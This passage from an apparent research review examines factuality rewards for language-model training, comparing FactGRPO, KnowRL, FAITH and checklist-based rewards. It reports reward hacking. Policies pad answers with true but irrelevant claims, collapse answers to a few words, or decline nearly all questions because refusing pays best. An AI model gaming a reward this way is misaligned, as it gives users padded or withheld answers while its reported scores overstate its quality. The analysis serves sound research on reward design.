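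Neither share is fixed. The added criterion requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which probably inflates its effect. But the training judge applied it badly, marking it unmet for 56% of paraphrases that preserved the content of the untrained model's answers. A better judge might have made the criterion more useful. The aggregation's share includes any benefit from having the judge consider several criteria together.

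One possible cause of the remaining 36% to 39% is the strength of optimization. When the team combined ProRubric with a mild penalty for drifting, appropriateness reached 48.0, recovering 78% of the loss, and coverage was 30.5, still above the untrained model's. The same penalty barely helped under the plain sum, where appropriateness was only 27.9.

A defender of the sum could blame all the harm on missing criteria, because adding a criterion such as "is a good answer overall" would fix almost any rubric if it had enough weight and an accurate judge. The judge would then be scoring the whole answer, and the other criteria would hardly matter.

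## Does training on claim scores make answers more truthful?

With rubrics, one broad criterion about the whole answer fixed part of the problem caused by summing. Researchers at Meta tried something similar with claim scores, adding a judge's overall preference to a reward for factual precision. They reported large gains, but an independent team that later repeated the training with much less computing power found almost none.

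### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to score long answers during reinforcement learning. If an answer makes T claims and web searches support F of them, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ,

where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

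The first term penalizes false claims. The second reduces the incentive to raise precision by saying less. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could recall reliably. The third term discourages true claims that don't answer the question. In an early experiment at Meta, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

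The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also rewards extra claims. One supported claim out of one gives 0.5, while nine out of nine give 0.9. Adding a claim raises F / (T + 1) on average whenever the claim's chance of passing is above the current value. That value is always below 1, so adding a claim that is certain to pass always raises it.

The main version of the reward sets μ to 0.1. Suppose every claim passes and the judge prefers only the sound warfarin answer. That answer then earns 5/6 + 0.1, or about 0.93, and the repetitive one earns 10/11, or about 0.91. With five more paraphrases, the repetitive answer earns 15/16, or about 0.94, which is more than the sound answer earns.

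Padding raises the score more when precision is low. A biography with 10 of 25 claims supported scores 10/26, or about 0.38. Adding six supported but irrelevant claims raises this to 16/32, or 0.50, an increase larger than the judge's preference adds.

The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers selected for high precision, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the starting model's.

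| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

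The main model, in the fourth row, was trained without a separate detail term, yet its answers contain 23% more supported claims than the starting model's, as one might expect from the arithmetic above.

The reward that led to the highest precision also produced the answers GPT-4o rated lowest. Chen and colleagues found that general statements in those answers, which were true but less relevant to the question, had inflated both precision and detail. Adding the judge's term to the reward largely corrected this, but giving detail more weight brought the problem back.

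Padding can't account for the whole gain, though. It raises precision by adding true claims without removing false ones, but here the number of unsupported claims fell by about half, so the policy must have dropped or replaced many of them. It is harder to tell whether any replacements were equally useful, because VeriScore was both the reward and the test, and no humans checked the answers.

### Five methods on one model

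Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others:

- FLAME trains a model to prefer those of its own answers that have higher factual precision.
- FactAlign uses claim scores to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers, gives some credit for declining to answer, and checks facts in the model's reasoning.
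- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and rewards it accordingly. It also trains on short questions.

The team trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them the same way. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. For the last two columns, a language model first removed claims irrelevant to the request. F1@20 is F1@K with K set to 20.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims only (%) | F1@20, relevant claims only (%) |
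|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

With two exceptions, no method significantly beat the untrained model on the biographies, a set of general factual requests, or two sets of short questions.

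FAITH's precision on relevant claims is measured on very short biographies. FAITH learns from short reference answers, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. An answer that short has few chances to be wrong, but it is useless as a biography.

The other is FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@20 on relevant claims. The gain is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20, and it probably didn't come from the reward. Before the relevance filter was applied, F1@20 rose from 37.0 for the untrained model to 39.4 after FactGRPO's supervised stage, then fell to 38.3 after reinforcement learning.

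FactGRPO made the model less truthful on short questions in the sense that it gave more wrong answers. Before training, the model declined to answer 81% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and got 15% wrong. After training, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong, while its share of correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Again, nearly all of the change came from the supervised stage.

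Amatya and colleagues also tested each method in a setup close to its original one. They reproduced KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7% on 500 questions. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, so declining gives the highest expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds.

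The best result for claim scores came from FactAlign's published model. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, and the improvement held when the team replaced web search with Wikipedia. The score fell when the team retrained FactAlign on a smaller model without the general-purpose data its developers had mixed in, so the gain may depend on that data as well as on the claim scores.

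### True claims that nobody asked for

Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, and the average reward rose with the number of such claims. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. If the answer had ended before the explanation, it would have contained no claims and received 0.

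Removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of every method that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. These drops are probably too large, because the filter also removed some relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. VeriScore was also too strict, since they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

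Amatya and colleagues describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking. Their results show that the reward pays for such claims, but not that training caused them. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives the number of irrelevant true claims per answer:

| | Biographies | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The untrained model pads its biographies slightly more than the trained one does. The 36% share is also the lowest among the methods that write long answers, which range up to 46%. The policy had barely learned to raise its reward by any means. In the first of the team's two FactGRPO runs, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718.

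The original experiments at Meta are better evidence that this kind of reward causes padding, because optimization clearly worked there and the win rate fell as precision rose. However, nobody counted the irrelevant claims in those answers.

Policies can also easily take true statements from retrieved documents. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that policies rewarded for staying faithful to retrieved text learn to copy it, and that common defences only change how they hack the reward.

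### Why the results differ

The reproduction can't refute the gain Meta reported. Its FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The team also trained each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it when the team checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results.

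Another test comes from Luo and colleagues, who used nearly the same reward to train five models as a baseline for their own method. Splitting F1@K into precision and recall shows what changed.

| Model | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
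| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 63.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 67.7 | 80.6 |

The two Llama models improved by producing more claims. Their precision hardly rose, so they probably produced more false claims as well as more true ones.

By contrast, training a model on VeriScore reduced the share of unsupported claims by about 21 points in the paper on binary retrieval-augmented reward. Similar rewards have therefore changed precision by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points. The studies used different prompts, training lengths and starting models, and none of them varied these one at a time. Training on claim scores can reduce false claims, but it is unclear when it does.

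### Rewards that check a prepared list

None of these rewards measures which facts are missing, including those that count supported claims, as F1@K does. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add that the right number of facts depends on the question and can't be inferred from how much models usually write. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) likewise calls a fixed target number of facts coarse and potentially unreliable.

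Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, put a list of specific facts into the reward. They prepare it before training:

1. Sample eight answers to each question from the starting model.
2. Extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia.
3. Keep the supported claims, and drop duplicates and minor points. About 10 or 11 remain.

During training, a verifier marks each item on the list as stated correctly, contradicted or missing. If the counts are C, X and M,

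recall reward = C / (C + X + M), precision reward = C / (C + X).

A third reward, which covers claims outside the list, averages another model's estimates of how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns of figures come from two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and the win rate comes from a third benchmark.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | Precision (%) | Recall, by count (%) | Win rate (%) |
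|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | |
| List only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Truth estimates only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |

Training on truth estimates alone made the policy accurate but much less informative. Adding the list kept the amount of information up, and precision still rose by about 12 points.

The list partly addresses omission, because a policy loses reward for leaving out a listed fact and can't make up for it within the recall term by adding irrelevant true claims. During training, the share of listed facts included in answers rose from about 40% to 75%.

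But the list contains only facts that appeared in at least one of the starting model's eight tries. If none of them warned against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the list would not include that warning. Every item also counts equally. Even if the warning were one of 11 items, leaving it out would lower the reward by about 0.02, with the team's weight of one quarter for recall. The published tests measure recall by counting supported claims, so they don't show whether the trained policy omits fewer important facts on new questions.

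Jafari and colleagues avoid the first two problems in an evaluation method, which they haven't used for training. They take the facts from outside sources, and a language model rates each from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of the two gives the fact's weight. If the two ratings count equally, a fact rated 5 on both has a weight of 1 and a fact rated 2 on both has a weight of 0.25, so omitting the first lowers the score four times as much. The method still depends on the sources containing the crucial fact and on the model rating it as important.

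### An experiment that could settle the question

An independent team should first run FactGRPO at full length with several random seeds. Meta has released the code and data. The team should score the starting model, the model after its supervised stage, and several versions saved during reinforcement learning. It should also train with and without the judge's term in the reward. If irrelevant claims increase during training only when that term is absent, the rest of the reward caused the increase and the judge's term prevents it.

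The tests should count false claims per answer as well as precision. They should also measure whether the answer still contains the facts that matter. GAMUT, a benchmark that Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, is a good candidate. Human annotators verified its checklists, which sort facts into three levels of importance and include checks on the order of steps. At each level, an answer scores

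(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted).

An answer scores 0.8 if it meets eight of ten checks and misses the other two, but 4/12, or about 0.33, if it contradicts those two instead. The three levels then count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. The best of the 14 models tested scored 58.7%.

GAMUT doesn't score material outside its checklists, so the experiment would also need separate counts of repeated and irrelevant claims. Finally, people should check a sample of whole answers, including what those answers imply. Chen and colleagues cite a cost of about $4 per answer for human fact-checking, so checking 500 answers from each of three models would cost about $6,000.
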